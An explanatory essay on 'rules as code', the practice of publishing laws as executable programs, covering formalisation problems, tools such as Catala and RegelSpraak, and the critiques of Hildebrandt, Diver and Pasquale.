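# Can law be written as code? The critique of rules as code by Hildebrandt, Diver and Pasquale

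## What rules as code proposes, and how a law is turned into code

Rules as code is the practice of publishing laws and regulations in a form that computers can execute, or drafting them that way from the start. For example, a government would publish the text of a child benefit law together with a program that works out who qualifies and how much they get. Civil servants in New Zealand coined the name around 2018, and public sector teams in Australia, Canada, France and Jersey have experimented with the idea.

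Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether a law can become a program without losing its meaning. The legal theorists Mireille Hildebrandt, Laurence Diver and Frank Pasquale argue that law works through texts whose meaning people can contest in court, and that code removes much of this ability to contest it. Defenders of rules as code, many of them government drafters and technologists, reply that computers already apply a lot of law, and that one official, visible encoding would be better than hundreds of private ones.

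### From a sentence to a program

Take an invented allowance: "A parent living with a child who earns less than 1,000 in a month receives 200." Formalisation means restating such a rule in symbols with fixed conditions and results, so that conclusions follow by deduction. A first attempt looks like this:

```
IF    parent lives with child in month
AND   income of parent in month < 1000
THEN  pay parent 200
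```

The program cannot run yet, because nobody has told it what "lives with" and "income" mean. Choosing one meaning for a term that could bear several is called disambiguation, and the coder has to do it for every term before the computer will produce anything. Even this short sentence raises a fair number of questions:

- Who must earn less than 1,000, the parent or the child? The grammar allows both, and the attempt above has already picked the parent.
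- If separated parents share custody and the child spends alternate weeks with each, do both "live with" the child, or only one?
- Does a parent of three children receive 200 or 600?
- Does income mean pay before tax or after it?
- Do wages count in the month when the parent earned them, or in the month when the money arrived?

Whether wages count when they are paid or when they are earned can decide whether a parent gets the allowance. Suppose a parent earns 900 a month and receives the January wage in January, but the employer pays the February wage early, on 31 January. If wages count when paid, the parent's January income is 1,800 and the parent loses the 200. If they count when earned, the January income is 900 and the 200 is due. An official working from the text could notice the oddity and ask what the allowance is for, but the program applies its author's choice to every parent whose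 employer pays early. Two careful coders may well choose differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that this happened when legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act.

A legislature could settle some of these points, but not all of them, by adding definitions. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words leave some future cases undecided. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about electric toy cars. "Lives with" is open in the same way. A coder can add a line for alternate weeks, but that line won't settle a later case about a child who spends term time at boarding school.

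None of this arises when a government only puts its statutes online in a structured format. A legal text is machine-readable when tags mark its structure (sections, dates, cross-references), so that software can find the parts. Britain and New Zealand publish legislation this way. Rules are machine-consumable when someone has represented their logic, so that software can draw conclusions from them. With a machine-readable version of the invented allowance, a search engine could find the sentence, but software would need a machine-consumable version to refuse the 200.

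### The case for an official encoding

Mohun and Roberts (2020) made the case for rules as code at length in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that studies and advises on public policy. The OECD uses working papers to share preliminary research and stimulate discussion, and this one carries a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. Its publication therefore doesn't mean that the OECD endorses the proposal.

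Mohun and Roberts ask governments to produce an official machine-consumable version of some of their rules, alongside the ordinary-language version. Ideally, drafters and programmers would write both at the same time, each draft influencing the other, until every provision has a counterpart in code. The government would then publish the code so that agencies, employers, banks and software firms could connect their own systems to it.

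Proponents of rules as code want to fix a process in which people interpret a rule each time it is handed over, usually without recording their choices. Policy officials decide what the rule should achieve, legislative drafters write it, and the legislature adopts the text. Agencies then turn the text into operating manuals, and programmers turn the manuals into software. Every affected company repeats this work for itself. Mohun and Roberts borrow an example from Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey who defends a more modest version of rules as code. A provision in New South Wales offered a grant to parents of children aged four and a half to eighteen. Any reader understands "four and a half", but a coder has to define half a year exactly. If the coder counts it as 182.5 days and measures age from the moment of birth, a child born at seven in the morning reaches the threshold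 at seven in the evening. Measuring age to the minute might exclude families who should reasonably have qualified.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) gives more serious examples of what happens when programmers and legal experts work separately. French military pay involves 174 different bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernise the payroll system, then scrapped it after some military spouses had received a paycheck of three cents. In the United States, nearly a million people got the wrong pandemic relief payment or none because of a programming mistake at the tax authority.

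These cases support what is probably the OECD paper's best argument, which is that governments and firms that administer rules by computer will encode them anyway. The choice is then between code that a government publishes and takes responsibility for and code in private or ageing systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The objection that encoding fixes a rule's meaning also applies to this hidden encoding, which already happens every day. However, the argument gives no reason to automate rules that nobody would otherwise automate.

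Mohun and Roberts expect rules as code to bring results closer to what the legislature intended, more consistent treatment, lower compliance costs, less dependence on lawyers for simple questions, and the chance to test a reform before enacting it. Most of these benefits are forecasts, but some of the tools existed in 2020. OpenFisca, an open-source model of tax and benefit rules that began in the French government in 2011, powered Mes Aides, a public website where people could check their eligibility for 30 benefits in under seven minutes. In Australia, a legal research institute coded the constitutional and electoral rules on who may stand for the federal parliament, and users could work through them in a questionnaire.

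They also acknowledge that they knew of no government that had embedded the approach on a large scale. They recommend starting with prescriptive rules that call for little discretion, such as eligibility criteria and calculations. They accept that some laws, such as one against hate speech, are useful partly because their application can develop from case to case, and that coded rules could lock in an interpretation. They leave open who pays when a business follows official code that is wrong. They want a human to review contested decisions, especially if a country gives the code the force of law. In one of their future scenarios, governments extend the method, after early successes, to areas where it does not belong.

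### What the commentators objected to

*Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020) contains the comments sent from La Trobe University in Melbourne when the OECD put a draft out for consultation. The most searching are by Jeffrey Barnes, who writes on statutory interpretation. He argues that a statute is incomplete when parliament passes it. Judges, and far more often officials and lawyers, complete it by reading it together with other statutes, the general law and the facts of the case. Doubts about meaning can arise from events after enactment, so better drafting can reduce them but not eliminate them. Barnes draws a comparison with the plain-language movement, which improved legislation but never delivered the certainty some of its supporters had hoped for.

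Barnes cites Australia's High Court for the view that the legal meaning of a provision ordinarily matches its grammatical meaning. On that view, a programmer who codes the ordinary meaning would usually be right. In the remaining cases, the result depends on the code's legal standing. Barnes thinks code meant to bind the courts would breach the separation of powers. Code with the standing of a worked example printed in a statute would be lawful, but the statutory rule would override it wherever the two conflicted. It would also have to be reasonably attributable to parliament, which is doubtful if ordinary members could not follow the analysis. Barnes thinks code that merely helps officials with routine work is feasible, but that calling it "official" is misleading.

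The draft referred to an "authoritative" version of the rules, a stronger word than the final paper's "official". Pompeu Casanovas objected to the draft's wording because, under the rule of law, a government cannot fix the meaning of a law once and for all. The OECD's *Report Launch* credits the consultation with several changes but does not list them, so it is unknown whether his objection led to this one. The change addresses his objection better than it addresses Barnes's, and the final paper still lists the legal status of coded rules as an unresolved question.

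Casanovas wants more formalisation, tested in particular fields and under democratic control. But he points out that vague wording in a statute is often deliberate and comes from a political process that is rarely peaceful. So a coder who has to choose one meaning may be deciding something the legislature chose to leave open.

Louis de Koker raised the question of liability. He notes that coded exceptions cover only the situations the coders foresaw, and that the cost of correcting the other cases should be subtracted from any promised efficiency gains. He cites the case of Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who received a computer-generated letter from the tax office offering to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum of A$839,115.43. He paid in full and on time, but the office then claimed roughly A$335,000 more in interest. The Federal Court sided with the office because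 no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision to hold the office to. De Koker acknowledges that the letter had nothing to do with rules as code, but the case shows that an agency can adopt a technology and decline to be bound by its mistakes. A promise of "official" code is of little use to a citizen unless the government rules out such refusals beforehand.

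### How encoding is done

Researchers were turning laws into code long before the practice was called "rules as code". In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program, and Philip Leith attacked the approach the same year. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* quotes a passage in which Leith says that legal knowledge does not divide into neat blocks that researchers can formalise one by one.

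New Zealand's Better Rules project focused on who should take part in making rules. For three weeks in 2018, policy specialists, legislative drafters, business analysts, service designers and software developers worked together on two existing statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. They first drew a concept model, which shows how the law's terms relate to one another, and a decision model, which shows the order of the questions that lead to a result. They used these models to write plain rule statements, then used the statements to write both legislative text and software. The work contributed to a rebate calculator for low-income ratepayers and a planning tool for new parents. The team also reported that rules are difficult to encode when policymakers did not have encoding in mind, and that some rules are unsuitable for it. As Diver notes, one of the experiments covered only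 one part of one piece of legislation, to keep the problem manageable, which is the kind of partition that Leith thought law does not allow.

The Dutch tax authority instead uses RegelSpraak, a controlled natural language, meaning a restricted form of Dutch with a fixed grammar. Every rule has the form "result, if condition", and the conditions compare things a computer can check: numbers, dates, items on a list, and true-or-false values. A tax lawyer can read the rules without training in programming, and the authority's internal systems and website execute them. The restrictions give each sentence exactly one meaning, but they also limit what the language is used for. RegelSpraak handles calculations, and its users do not use it to describe powers, rights and duties, according to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025).

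Catala is a programming language that French and American researchers designed for statutes. A Catala file reproduces the statute paragraph by paragraph, with the code for each paragraph directly beneath it. Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this on section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and used it as a main residence for at least two of the previous five years. The exemption is limited to $250,000, but a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples.

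Statutes often work like this, with a general rule first and exceptions further down, and Catala copies the pattern by means of what logicians call prioritised default logic. Each quantity has a definition of the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where v is the ordinary value, c the condition for it, and e₁ to eₙ the exceptions. The program checks the exceptions first:

- If exactly one applies, its value wins.
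- If none applies and c is true, the result is v.
- If none applies and c is false, the definition yields no value.
- If two apply at once, the program stops with an error.

For the cap on the exemption, v is $250,000, and the $500,000 cap for married couples is an exception. The error is useful because it means that either the coder made a mistake or the statute contradicts itself.

The coders had to make choices in translating even the first sentence of section 121. Catala measures durations in days and has no built-in year, so they converted "2 years" to 730 days, because a tax regulation sets the year at 365 days for this purpose. They also had to make explicit that the two years of owning the house and the two years of living in it need not coincide. A programmer writes Catala together with a lawyer to catch such points.

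Merigoux and colleagues have proved, with a proof-checking program, that the core steps of translating Catala into executable code preserve its meaning. Most government software has no such guarantee. But the proof covers only what happens after the Catala text is written, so it cannot show that the lawyer and the programmer read the statute correctly. Merigoux and colleagues present the finished code as sparing non-experts the need for expert interpretation, but it would be more accurate to say that experts have already interpreted the law for them. They limit the risk of misreading by designing Catala for tax, benefits, pensions and similar areas, where they think the law mostly describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement.

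Within that field the method can find mistakes. The abstract of the 2021 paper reports a bug in the "official implementation" of French family benefits. The fault seems to have been in OpenFisca and not in the state's own calculator, since *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that Catala matched the official simulator and that OpenFisca was missing a rule.

### How far governments had gone by 2026

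Only a few governments and organisations have adopted rules as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists New Zealand's programme, the French public finance administration, which has used Catala to code parts of its tax law, and an Australian pilot with several federal agencies that is now moving to a production platform. It also lists Denmark, which has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018. This standard is looser, because drafters can meet it by writing rules that suit digital administration, without publishing any code. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) counts only a handful of organisations that have begun translating statutes into logic programs by hand. Nearly all of this work concerns taxes, benefits and similar calculations, the areas that Mohun and Roberts recommended in 2020.

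One obstacle is the work of converting law into code by hand. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts found no tool that could reliably do this without human help, but language models now write usable drafts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment on French tax law in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, produced syntactically valid Catala code 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax means only that the code obeys the grammar of the language, so a program that counts wages in the wrong month can still be valid. Mohun and Roberts also had a reservation about automatic conversion that better models do not remove. They thought much of the benefit came from lawyers and programmers having to argue over what a rule meant while there was still time to change it, and a machine that translates the finished text lets them skip that argument.

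## Hildebrandt and Pasquale on what code leaves out of law

Mohun and Roberts place the argument over a rule's meaning before publication. Mireille Hildebrandt, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks people must be able to keep arguing about it afterwards, because much of the law's protection of them depends on this. Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, thinks a person must answer for each legal decision and explain it in ordinary language. Neither denies that a computer can apply a simple rule.

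### Legal effect and the chance to dispute it

In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) starts from the use of words to create legal effects. A registrar who says "I declare you husband and wife" creates a marriage rather than describing one. Philosophers call this a speech act. Similarly, agreeing to a contract of sale creates two obligations, one to deliver and one to pay. A legal effect is such a change in rights, duties or status. It is distinct from the physical events, since the obligation to pay exists whether or not any money moves.

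Law attributes these effects through written rules, and people can read them in more than one way. Hildebrandt points out in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* that a speaker can correct a listener who misunderstands, but the author of a statute is absent when someone reads it. The legislature therefore loses some control over its own text, and a citizen can put a different reading to the agency that applies the statute. Hildebrandt calls this contestability and describes it as an affordance of text, something that text makes possible for its users.

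A dispute over what a law means also has to be settled. The words alone do not settle it, so whoever chooses between the readings must give the parties reasons. Under the rule of law, an independent court does this. If the government had the last word on its own rules, there would only be rule by law. Hildebrandt calls law that exists as written language and works through interpretation "text-driven law".

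Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law in Sydney and a cautious defender of rules as code, doubts that many people deal with statutes like this. In *Rules as code, the rule of law* (2025) she argues that legislation has become too long and complex. Officials work from internal manuals and the public from government websites. People who don't know that a benefit exists cannot claim it, and a right to object afterwards doesn't help them. Crawford and Janina Boughey found dozens of automated systems in Australia and Britain that tell users their legal position on matters from tax to business licences. Users are likely to take the answers for the law, although courts often give them little or no weight. Disclaimers make the answers less useful, and binding the government to the answers on a large scale would upset the principle that courts interpret statutes. Crawford therefore puts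 accuracy first. If drafters wrote statutes with code in mind, programmers would make fewer choices that they have no authority to make.

Crawford is right that the chance to dispute a rule is worth little to someone who has never heard of it. But a parent who is ineligible according to an accurate calculator may still have a good argument that the rule means something else. If a court accepts that argument from even one parent, it settles the rule's meaning for later cases. Hildebrandt acknowledges that nobody could take legal protection for granted under text-driven law either.

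### What changes when a rule becomes code

Hildebrandt uses the term "code-driven law" for legal norms or policies written in computer code. It covers contracts that software carries out automatically, decision systems in public agencies, and legislation written in code or for it. In COHUBICOL, the research project on computational law that Hildebrandt led, rules as code is one type of code-driven law.

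A legislature enacts a written statute, officials and citizens interpret and apply it, and a court can review what they did. With code, much of the interpretation happens before the program runs, when the rules are formalised and disambiguated. Hildebrandt says code-driven law folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke". In the invented allowance, the coder has decided how to treat the early wage before any parent applies.

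How literally to take the "one stroke" depends on the legal status of the code. A guide from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, *What are the sorts of things people mean*, reports that a minority of practitioners want the code to be the official source of law, while most still treat the human-language version as authoritative. If the human-language version is authoritative, a court could follow the statute and disregard the program. Hildebrandt accepts that the output remains contestable as long as the system is under the rule of law. She fears that people will sue because the system has misclassified them, that the lawsuits will cancel out the savings, and that the legislature will respond by restricting challenges. An agency could then apply arbitrary rules with perfect consistency. This is a forecast, and a government could avoid that outcome by leaving the right of appeal in place.

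### Freezing the future and scaling the past

The subtitle of Hildebrandt's chapter is "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". Code scales the past because it applies what people learned from earlier decisions to every later case. It freezes the future because the meaning the coder chose also governs circumstances nobody foresaw. In *Rules as code and the rule of law*, Kennedy (2024) calls a similar problem ossification.

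Hildebrandt thinks that exceptions added to fix such problems will always lag behind events, for the reason de Koker gave about foresight. More data would not solve this, because people act on their expectations of one another and adjust to the rules. Once parents know that wages count on the day of payment, some will ask their employers to pay a day later. A word such as "reasonable" can cover a new situation without an amendment. Hildebrandt says that code which fails to foresee events must be open to appeal when a result is unreasonable. Coders could provide for such appeals, but this would bring back the ambiguity they had removed.

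Her argument is strongest for words with an open texture. A judge has hardly more room than a program to interpret the figure "1,000" in a statute. Harry Surden, a law professor in Colorado, had made this point more generally nine years earlier in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011). He calls a legal outcome determinate to the extent that people can predict it, and argues that determinacy varies from one area of law to another. A driver below the speed limit can be fairly sure of not breaking it. But he cites a study in which experts on constitutional law correctly predicted only 59% of US Supreme Court decisions.

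Surden explains the variation by the choices officials have about which rules to apply, how to read them and whether to make an exception. Tax software works because American tax officials and courts mostly stick to a known set of rules and refrain from reopening it. If they often went outside that set, the same words would be harder to compute. Contestability therefore depends on how institutions behave as well as on the text, a point Hildebrandt's account tends to understate. Legislatures can also reduce these choices with "meta-rules", which tell officials how to use other rules. But Surden thinks that in many areas, perhaps most, greater determinacy would be undesirable because the law would become less flexible and less fair.

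In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) object that theorists of code, Hildebrandt among them, base their picture of law on old fields such as contract and crime. Modern states also issue masses of compliance regulation, which prescribes conduct step by step. A duty to install a fire alarm of a certain specification leaves much less to argue about in court than a duty not to injure people through negligence. Governments wrote compliance rules long before they had computers, and many of these rules translate easily into checklists.

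Ződi and Bódig write mainly about technology that makes it impossible to break a rule, such as a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on the path. They doubt that such technology will replace law, because the people who own, design and supervise it still have legal duties. In their view, the law's focus shifts from the golfer to whoever sets up the cart. This is a good answer to predictions that law will die out, but it only partly answers Hildebrandt, who worries about what the golfer can still dispute. Ződi and Bódig concede that courts lose some of their influence over the law when people can no longer break the rules.

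### Certainty, justice and instrumentality

Hildebrandt has another reason for keeping meanings open. She takes from Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher of the early twentieth century, the idea that law has three aims:

- Legal certainty allows people to foresee the consequences of what they do.
- Justice requires a government to treat like cases alike, and to keep punishment and compensation in proportion.
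- Instrumentality means that law serves policies the legislature has chosen, such as full employment or public health.

These aims can conflict, and a court may have to put one ahead of the others in a particular case. But Hildebrandt thinks that a system which always favours the same aim has given up the rule of law. Legalism, which treats law as a set of rules that officials apply as they stand, always favours certainty. Legality also requires interpretation, reasons and the chance to object, so that the other two aims can be considered. Hildebrandt adopts Diver's term "computational legalism" for legalism carried out through code.

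For example, a parent who loses the 200 because of the early wage can foresee the loss by reading the rule. But a colleague on the same salary keeps the money, which is hard to defend as just, and the allowance fails to reach someone the legislature probably wanted to help.

Hildebrandt also says that legalism does not even deliver certainty, because later events can change what counts as a reasonable reading. This is plausible for a long-term contract interrupted by a war or an epidemic. It is less convincing for dates and thresholds, where people can predict the result of a fixed rule very well, even when it is unfair.

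### "Not computable in any final sense"

Hildebrandt concludes that law "is not computable in any final sense". Legal text can be interpreted in more than one way, so programmers can compute it in different ways, and the choice affects the people subject to the law. In a constitutional democracy, she says, that choice belongs to "the people" and the courts, not to software developers at technology companies or large law firms.

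A legal rule that programmers can compute in several ways can still be encoded. Hildebrandt objects to treating one encoding as the last word and to letting the wrong people pick it. A parliament that debated and enacted an encoding would partly answer the objection about who chooses, although Hildebrandt asks whether code could count as legislation if the lawmakers could not read it. The courts would still need the power to reject the encoding in a case that parliament had not foreseen.

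Hildebrandt has also made stronger claims. In the same chapter, she writes that code-driven law is really "public administration or technological management", and in a 2023 position paper she concluded that computational law "has no future in constitutional democracies". The argument from several readings does not by itself support claims this strong, because it is compatible with official code that a court can overrule.

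One passage in the chapter seems to offer mathematical support. Hildebrandt's third constraint, after formalisation and disambiguation, is that nobody can assume a formal system is complete and consistent, which limits how far anyone can verify that code is correct. A footnote connects this with Gödel's theorem and the Church–Turing thesis. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with a mechanically checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor refute. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing found related limits on computation. Turing's result implies that no single program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop on that input.

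None of this is an argument against encoding a benefit rule. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still check a particular program. The invented allowance compares one number with 1,000 and looks up one yes-or-no fact. It has no loops, so it always stops. Many benefit rules use only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed rates. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that arithmetic of this limited kind is complete and decidable, so a procedure exists to settle every question that can be stated in it. Merigoux and colleagues' proof for Catala is another example of successful verification. No theorem can settle whether "income" means wages earned or wages paid, but that is a problem about meaning, and Hildebrandt's argument about it does not need Gödel's work.

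### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt proposes legal protection by design rather than asking governments to give up computers. She contrasts it with "legal by design", which three American scholars proposed as a way for banks to cope with complicated regulation. Under legal by design, developers take the rules as given and build systems that comply with them. Hildebrandt objects that this neglects what the rules are for. She also asks how anyone could check such a system if the regulation is already too complex for a human auditor.

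Legal protection by design starts by asking how a system affects people's position under basic principles such as privacy, non-discrimination and fair trial. Designers then alter the system so that nobody loses protection. Lawyers and engineers do this work together with the people who will be subject to the system's decisions. At a minimum, Hildebrandt wants an effective right of appeal, a meaningful explanation of the system's logic, a legal justification from whoever uses the system, and an independent court to enforce these requirements.

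Hildebrandt insists that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. Benefits software could report that it refused a claim because January income was 1,800 and the limit was 1,000. That explains the refusal completely but gives no legal reason for counting the February wage in January. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, she suggests an "objection" button that leads to a competent human being. She also wants legislatures to decide on such safeguards when they prepare a law, so that the chance to object does not depend on the goodwill of a software supplier. Advocates of rules as code could accept most of this. The practical difficulty is the cost to an agency of employing people with the time and the power to depart from the software's result.

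### Pasquale's case for responsible persons

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, writes mainly about American civil law and the companies that sell substitutes for lawyers. Some supporters of these companies take the old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men" to mean that people should no longer apply the law. Pasquale's example of pure automation is a traffic camera that fines a motorist and takes the money from the motorist's bank account, with no appeal. He answers that people are still in charge of such a system, but responsibility has moved from officials and judges to programmers, whom the motorist cannot question.

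Pasquale accepts quite a lot of automation. He sees no problem with getting a fishing licence from a chatbot, and he approves of an app that helps people in Maryland apply to seal a simple juvenile record. He thinks software that replaces lawyers may be welcome when little is at stake and the person is unlikely to get better help. Many Americans who cannot afford a lawyer are in that position.

Pasquale doubts that code can handle cases that need judgement about meaning or conflicting duties. American health privacy rules, for example, require a clinic to post a notice where patients can read it. Researchers have broken such provisions into subject, action, object and purpose, which Pasquale considers useful for study. But the clinic still has to decide whether it must make sure that patients read the notice, and what to do if a patient refuses to sign. In a 1960 court case, a buyer and a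 seller of frozen chicken disagreed over whether "chicken" meant only young birds. Pasquale also defends legal standards that courts develop case by case, because they allow the law to adapt without leaving judges free to do as they like.

Pasquale uses the DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain software in 2016, to illustrate what he expects to happen when people try to do without such judgement. An attacker withdrew more than $50 million in a way the code allowed. Some enthusiasts thought the attacker should keep the money because they considered the code to be the agreement. Instead, developers changed the underlying software so that investors could recover their money, and defended the change in ordinary language. Pasquale concludes that people had governed the fund all along.

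Pasquale's argument that the explanation must come from a person relies on a view of the rule of law that the American scholar Richard Fallon calls the Legal Process conception. On this view, a decision is lawful only if the procedure was fair, someone has connected the result to existing law by reasoned argument, and a court can review it. Pasquale adds that someone has to bear the consequences of being wrong. A lawyer who gives careless advice may have to pay damages. DoNotPay, an app for contesting parking tickets that advertised itself as a "robot lawyer", disclaimed liability for errors and required users to cover the company's losses if their use of the service led to a claim.

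A government could change some of this by statute. It could ban such disclaimers, as Pasquale recommends, and hold a named official accountable for each published encoding. His argument therefore supports conditions on the use of code more than it shows what code cannot express. He also argues from performance, citing the claim that a human with a computer could still beat the best chess computer. Such advantages may disappear as machines improve, but someone will still have to be accountable when benefits are wrongly refused.

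Pasquale's discussion of tax software is also a problem for Crawford's defence of rules as code. He reports Lawrence Zelenak's argument that Congress used to avoid complicated calculations because ordinary taxpayers had to do them on paper. When software took over the arithmetic, this restraint disappeared and the tax code became more complicated. Official encodings could have the same effect, and people would depend even more on calculators. Crawford herself ends by asking whether governments should legislate on this scale.

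In his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Pasquale extends the argument to medicine, teaching, journalism and other work. He proposes four laws: AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, not counterfeit humanity, not intensify arms races, and always indicate who created, controls and owns it. The fourth law generalises his point about programmers whom nobody can question. His earlier article also describes a small arms race, in which automated appeals against parking tickets lead cities to watch the streets more closely.

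Pasquale and Hildebrandt agree that law depends on language, but they differ on what protects the people subject to it. Pasquale relies on professionals with duties to their clients and the public, and wants software to remain their tool. Hildebrandt relies on the openness of text to interpretation and on courts that are independent of the government, and she wants engineers to build machines that give people new ways to object. Suppose an agency publishes its encoding of the rules for a minor benefit, and a named official answers for it and explains each refusal. Pasquale would have little left to object to, but Hildebrandt would still ask whether a claimant could persuade a court that the official had encoded the wrong meaning.

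## Diver on which uses of code are legitimate

Laurence Diver worked with Hildebrandt on COHUBICOL and shares her concern for the claimant who wants to dispute an encoding. He asks what designers must build into software so that people can object to it, and how much of the law governments can encode before objections become pointless.

### Computational legalism

In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) compares software companies with parliaments. A parliament must follow set procedures before it restricts what people may do. A company that designs a payment system or a door lock can restrict them just as effectively, usually without having to justify itself to anyone. Diver thinks this power needs a justification whoever holds it, and that companies should not release code that lacks such a justification.

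Diver calls the problem computational legalism. COHUBICOL's *Digisprudence and the design of legitimate code*, which announces an earlier article on the theory, lists six features of it. Diver takes the name of the first, ruleishness, from the American scholar James Grimmelmann. It means that code applies a rule exactly when its conditions are met, however close the case. Diver borrows the example of a library from the legal theorist Zenon Bańkowski. A librarian may let a student who fell ill before an exam keep a book longer. If the library lends ebooks that delete themselves on the due date, the student has nobody to ask for an extension.

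The other five features are:

- **Opacity:** users often cannot see the rules they are under. Diver mentions a torch app that also tracked where the phone was.
- **Immediacy:** code takes effect at once. A webcam may start streaming as soon as its owner plugs it in, with the password still set to "admin".
- **Immutability:** a design stays fixed until someone changes it, and sometimes nobody can. Sony BMG had to recall more than seven million music CDs because of the copy-protection software on them.
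- **Pervasiveness:** one design decision can affect a huge number of people. Facebook made the news feed the default page for all its users.
- **Private production:** companies write code behind trade secrecy. After a serious data breach, the toy maker VTech changed its terms to make customers responsible and left the product's design alone.

Designers can avoid much of this. A speed camera is as rigid as the library's software, but a person can look at the photograph, see an ambulance and cancel the fine. Diver agrees that code need not, in principle, be legalistic. But he complains that companies have little reason to design it otherwise, so he proposes standards for them.

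### From good laws to good software

Diver takes his standards from two theories about what makes a law acceptable regardless of its content. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a legislature can fail to make law at all if, for example, it keeps its rules secret, makes them unintelligible, demands the impossible or changes them constantly. He also argued that officials must act in line with the rules they announced.

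Luc Wintgens, who works on the theory of legislation, adds that a legislature must give people reasons each time it limits their freedom. It should explain why a strict rule is better than a milder measure, and give stronger reasons for heavier restrictions. The rule must fit with other rules and also be justified by good reasons from outside the law. The legislature must also keep checking whether the justification still holds.

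Some of these standards apply to software almost unchanged. Fuller's ban on impossible rules covers a website that asks visitors to consent to cookies but shuts out anyone who refuses. His warning about frequent change needs an addition, because code that nobody can change is also dangerous. Diver turns the standards into affordances that software should have.

| Affordance | What the design should make possible | Example |
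|---|---|---|
| Choice | Users can make a meaningful decision at the right moment | The owner of a smart thermostat accepts the heating control and refuses the profiling |
| Transparency of provenance | Users can find out who supplied the parts | A website names the outside companies whose code it runs |
| Transparency of purpose | Users can learn why an unexpected function is there | The maker of a torch app has to justify tracking location |
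| Transparency of operation | Users can follow what the software is doing | An interface shows what pressing a button will set off |
| Delay | Users have time to think before something important happens | A phone asks for a permission when an app needs it |
| Oversight | The maker can correct the code after release | A manufacturer commits to supplying updates |
| Contestability | Users can challenge the software in court, with usable evidence | People accused of fraud can obtain the system's logs |

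Designers have to weigh these together, since a push-button device has less room for choice than a social network. But Diver treats contestability as the backstop for every product, because a user can still take a company to court if it gets one of the others wrong. Daithí Mac Síthigh, who reviewed the earlier article for Jotwell, called contestability the core of the scheme because it gives power to institutions as well as individuals.

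Diver's example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which had bugs that produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. When a shortfall appeared, the system cut off the branch manager's access to the relevant logs. English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence that it isn't, and the managers could not get that evidence. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 of them, and no court examined the bugs directly until 2019.

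Horizon shows why access to evidence matters, but also how little a designer can guarantee. The managers' cases were heard in court, and the courts accepted the computer's records. Better logs would have helped the managers, and so would a different legal presumption about computer evidence. Some scholars have since proposed one, but only judges or a legislature can adopt it.

*Digisprudence* covers all software that regulates conduct, and most of its examples are consumer products. Not all its standards suit public benefits. For instance, a claimant can hardly choose whether an income limit applies. Its standards of transparency, oversight and contestability fit much better.

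### How far encoding can go

Diver turned to rules as code in his later study for COHUBICOL. He places its uses on a scale, according to how much of the work of written law the software takes over, rather than giving one verdict on them all.

Diver treats tagging a text's structure as one of the least harmful uses of code. The European Commission and the British government have built drafting software that adds the tags while the drafter types. The tags let readers search only the sections they want, or see the law as it stood on a given date. People lose almost nothing, because the words stay the same and hardly anyone disputes whether a passage is a "section". Diver searched a case-law database for such a dispute and found none. He is more cautious about tags for the date a provision came into force, since a wrong date could mislead someone about their rights.

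The next use is checking a draft's logic. Software can find a condition that nobody could meet, or a reference to a section that does not exist. As early as 1977, Jeffrey Meldman modelled American civil procedure as a diagram of states and transitions, which made anomalies in the rules obvious. Parliament still enacts ordinary text, but the text has fewer mistakes, so courts spend less time repairing bad drafting. However, someone has to decide which rules to model. Diver also warns that a model good enough for drafters, who know its limits, may mislead the public if an agency reuses it to give advice.

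Languages that execute rules, such as Catala and RegelSpraak, go further. A legal expert can check the code, and many systems can then run the same version. This is better than dozens of private encodings, but a mistaken reading also spreads to every system that runs the code. The code also goes out of date when a legislature amends the statute or a court reads it differently. Lawyers say that a statute is "always speaking", because courts can apply its words to new circumstances. Diver says the risk with an inaccurate encoding is that it is "never listening". He agrees with the New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes that an encoding is one interpretation of the law and should be presented as such.

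In the most far-reaching use, a legislature would enact the code itself. Meng Weng Wong, a Singapore researcher, has imagined drafters treating the code as authoritative and generating the English from it. Diver objects that the public would then read the English while the state enforced the code, and people with access to the code would know the law better than everyone else.

His main reason for never giving code legal effect concerns the courts. Suppose a judge finds a gap in a coded law and fills it with a written judgment. A programmer, probably one who works for the government, must then turn the judgment into code. So the government interprets the court's interpretation, and if it does this badly, any judgment that corrects the mistake will also have to be turned into code.

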